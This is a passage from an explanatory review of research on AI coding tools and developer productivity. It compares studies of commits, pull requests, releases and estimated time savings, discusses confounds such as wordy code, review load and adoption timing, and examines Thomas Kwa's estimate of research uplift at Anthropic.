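Only the increase in commits is statistically significant for assistants, while all three increases in code are significant for agents. These are averages over everyone at a company that adopted the tools, including engineers who never used them, so the effect on users is probably larger.

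The agent figures show that code counts are hard to interpret. Lines rose slightly more than pull requests, so the average pull request contained about 6% more lines. If AI-written code uses over 6% more lines to do the same work, the average pull request contained less work than before.

The last row uses a better measure, because companies usually mark an issue as resolved only once the code is in use. Issues can change size too, so Chen and Stratton trained a model to predict how long each would take an engineer, and found no change in the average predicted time. This is good evidence against splitting, since smaller issues should have shorter predicted times. It is weaker evidence against issues growing after they are written, if the model mostly learns from their descriptions.

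Code review explains at least part of the gap between code and finished work. After companies adopted agents, reviews took longer, reviewers left more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. METR's trials left out the time other people spent reviewing, so they couldn't have measured this effect. If a team gets 23% more pull requests and each takes 10% longer to review, its reviewers need 35% more hours, even if every author finishes issues faster.

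Chen and Stratton's comparison could fail if companies adopt AI when their output is about to change anyway. A company with a big product to build might rush the purchase through, and its code would have increased even without AI. Chen and Stratton argue that adoption dates depend largely on how long security checks, legal approval and pilots take, and that this has little to do with growth. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (2026) uses a narrower source of variation in timing, comparing companies whose contracts came up for review earlier with those reviewed later. A contract date is less likely to coincide with a busy period, but that study measures hiring and employment instead of software output.

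### Why releases rise less than code

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers through their public work on GitHub. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from exactly a year earlier, when fewer people could have been using AI undetected. The table shows the changes 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. The last column covers only agents that work alongside the developer.

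| Measure | Autocomplete (2022) | Interactive agents (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Lines changed | +228% | +741% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% |

A release is a packaged version of a project for people to use. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity*, an article about the paper, reports that AI users made 30% more releases than developers who didn't use AI. That figure adds the 10% increase for people who adopted autocomplete in 2022 to the 20% increase for people who adopted agents in 2025, so neither group had a 30% increase.

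Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage combines the output of the stage before with human effort. If AI multiplies the output of one stage by $A$ and human effort stays the same, their best-fitting version multiplies the output of the next stage by

$$G = \left(0.75\,A^{-3} + 0.25\right)^{-1/3}$$

Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by 3.28. From that increase, the model predicts 1.54 times as many files, close to the 1.51 times the researchers observed. In the model, even unlimited code would raise the number of files by only 59%, because someone still has to fit the lines together. The researchers call the model highly stylized and don't claim to have identified how software production works.

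Wordy code would produce a similar pattern. If half of the new lines were padding, useful code would have risen by a factor of 1.64 instead of 3.28, which is close to the 1.51-fold rise in files. Demirer and colleagues say this doesn't apply to autocomplete, because developers accept or reject each suggestion, but developers can accept wordy suggestions. Padding can't explain why releases rise less than pull requests, though.

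They also checked whether AI leads developers to make smaller commits, and found that the average number of lines per commit didn't fall. That check can miss developers splitting the same work into more commits if their code also gets wordier. If a change that used to take 200 lines and one commit now takes 400 lines and two commits, the number of commits doubles but lines per commit stay the same. For interactive agents, though, lines per commit roughly quadrupled. Code would have to be more than four times as wordy for each commit to contain less work, which is well above Kwa's range.

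The people in the comparison also change from row to row. The researchers can calculate a percentage change only for developers who had some of the measured activity before adoption, and most had made no recent releases. The row for lines includes 17,180 Claude Code adopters, but only 2,800 are in the row for releases. Developers who make releases are probably more active than average, and agents raised commits by 62% in the most active quarter of developers, compared with 217% in the least active. Some of the fall from 109% to 20% could therefore come from comparing different people, although Demirer and colleagues report that the pattern persists when they estimate effects separately by level of activity.

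For the same reason, 109% isn't the growth in total commits. A hobbyist who goes from one commit a week to two raises the figure more than a professional who goes from 100 to 110. Weighting the four activity groups by their earlier commits gives an increase of about 70%.

The comparison could be biased because people often pick up a new tool when they start a new project. Demirer and colleagues tried to measure this bias by applying the same method to Docker, a tool without AI that packages software so it runs the same way on any computer. Docker's adopters made 23% more commits in the long run. If all of that were bias, AI's effect on commits would still be large. Demirer and colleagues say Docker's effects were also much smaller than AI's at every other stage, but a small bias matters more for releases, because the increase there was only 20%.

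More releases don't necessarily mean more useful software either. New iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 per month before the spring of 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026, but the total number of ratings that each month's new apps received in their first three months stayed roughly flat. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether this is because most of the additional apps aren't very good or because people have no more time for apps than before.

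### Estimating how long the work would have taken

Another approach is to estimate how long finished work would have taken without AI. Amy Deng of METR did this with 5,305 transcripts of technical staff using the agent Claude Code, as listed in METR's *Notes*. AI models estimated how long an experienced person would have needed, and dividing that estimate by the time people actually spent gives a time savings factor.

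Deng calls this factor a soft upper bound on the true uplift. In her February note, METR (2026), she says people whose tasks show a tenfold saving probably don't create ten times as much value. One reason is that they use AI for things they would otherwise have skipped, so the factor is close to uplift on new tasks. The transcripts also cover only the work people gave to the agent. If someone spends two hours a day with Claude Code on tasks that would take twelve hours by hand, the factor is 6x. If AI doesn't help with the other six hours of an eight-hour day, the whole day's work would have taken 18 hours by hand, an uplift of 2.25x.

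The bound depends on the accuracy of the models' time estimates. If a model estimates an hour for a task that a colleague who knows the code could do in ten minutes, the factor is six times too high. Underestimates could put the factor below the true uplift.

Epoch AI, a research group, applied the same method to pull requests in the public repository for OpenAI's Codex. For each accepted pull request, three AI models estimated how long an experienced engineer would need to reproduce the final change alone and without AI. On a small but growing share of days, a single contributor produced work estimated at more than 24 hours. Using only accepted changes leaves out abandoned experiments, which transcripts include. But a pull request can contain several days of work, so a very productive day may partly reflect when someone submitted the code.

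### From eight times the code to twice the research

In July 2026, Thomas Kwa tried to infer the productivity of Anthropic's researchers from code volume alone. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa argued from this that coding agents had probably more than doubled its researchers' output.

In his simplest model, a researcher's output depends on code and on everything else, such as planning experiments and writing. If a share $\beta$ of the researcher's time went to coding before AI, and code output rises by a factor $M$ while other output stays the same, the uplift is

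$$U = M^{\beta}$$

With $M = 8$ and $\beta = 0.5$, this gives an uplift of 2.83x. The result hardly depends on how easily code can replace other work. If code is hard to substitute for other work, researchers with faster tools spend less time coding, so writing eight times as much code would require coding to be about 23 times as fast. If it is easy to substitute, they spend more time coding, and a speedup of about 5x is enough. Across that range, the uplift stays between 2.75x and 2.91x.

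It depends much more on $\beta$. Kwa chose one half because it was roughly the median of the values that people he asked found reasonable, and he acknowledges substantial uncertainty. The uplift is exactly 2x if researchers spent a third of their time coding, and lower if they spent less.

Wordiness matters about as much. Kwa's central estimate from the early-2025 trial is that code was 1.83 times as long when AI was allowed. The same ratio at Anthropic would put the rise in useful code at about 4.4x, and the simple model would then give 2.1x. A version in which AI helps less with important code gives 1.84x to 2.08x. Kwa doubts that wordiness explains most of the growth, because output per person rose from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 to 5.8 times in the next quarter, when AI was already writing most of the code. That is a reasonable argument about the later growth, but it doesn't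 show how much of the first 2.5x came from wordiness.

The calculation also assumes that researchers divide their time sensibly, and it has no control group, so it attributes the whole change since 2021–2024 to AI. Kwa's own central estimate is around 2.5x, and he notes that others at METR disagree.

In the GitHub data, developers who adopted interactive agents changed 8.4 times as many lines, almost the same increase as at Anthropic, but made only 20% more releases. An eightfold rise in code can therefore come with a small rise in finished products. This is a reason for caution, but it doesn't refute Kwa's estimate, because many of these developers were occasional contributors and releases are a poor proxy for research.

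### Everyday work compared with own-issue trials

| Study | Who selects the tasks | Fixed before AI is used? | Do people know they are being studied? | What researchers count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's own-issue trials | Developers, for the study | Yes | Yes | Hours per issue |
| Cui and colleagues | Normal work | No | Control group not told; others got an email promoting Copilot | Pull requests |
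| Gambacorta and colleagues | Normal work | No | Control group not told; others got instructions | Lines of code |
| Chen and Stratton | Normal work | No | Probably not, but employers track their activity | Code, resolved issues, completed projects |
| Demirer and colleagues | Normal work on public projects | No | Probably not | Everything from lines to releases |
| METR's transcript analysis | Staff, when they choose to use the agent | No | Unclear | Estimated hours saved |
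| Kwa | Normal work at Anthropic | No | Probably not | Merged code |

Studies of everyday work avoid the kind of issue selection that undermined METR's late-2025 trial, but most have a different selection problem because people or companies choose whether and when to adopt AI. Cui and colleagues' data show how much this can matter. When they compared developers before and after adoption without relying only on the random offer, the estimated effect on pull requests fell from 27% to 8% at Microsoft and rose from 18% to 53% at Accenture. The estimates based only on the random offer are imprecise enough that chance could explain both differences, but nothing in the data suggests that the bias always runs in one direction.

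People can still be under pressure when they don't know they are being studied. Engineers whose employer tracks pull requests, for example, have a reason to submit more of them. This was a risk in the company study that Kumar and colleagues ran without announcing it.

A company could combine the strengths of both designs by randomizing access to AI and tracking only issues that were already in its backlog, so that neither AI nor the study could affect which issues count. Researchers could compare how many issues each group closed, weighting each issue by a forecast of how long it would take. Developers with AI might still start with the issues that suit it best, so the trial would have to run long enough for them to reach the others. The trial would also miss any new work that people took on because of AI, and the company would have to find teams willing to go without agents for months.
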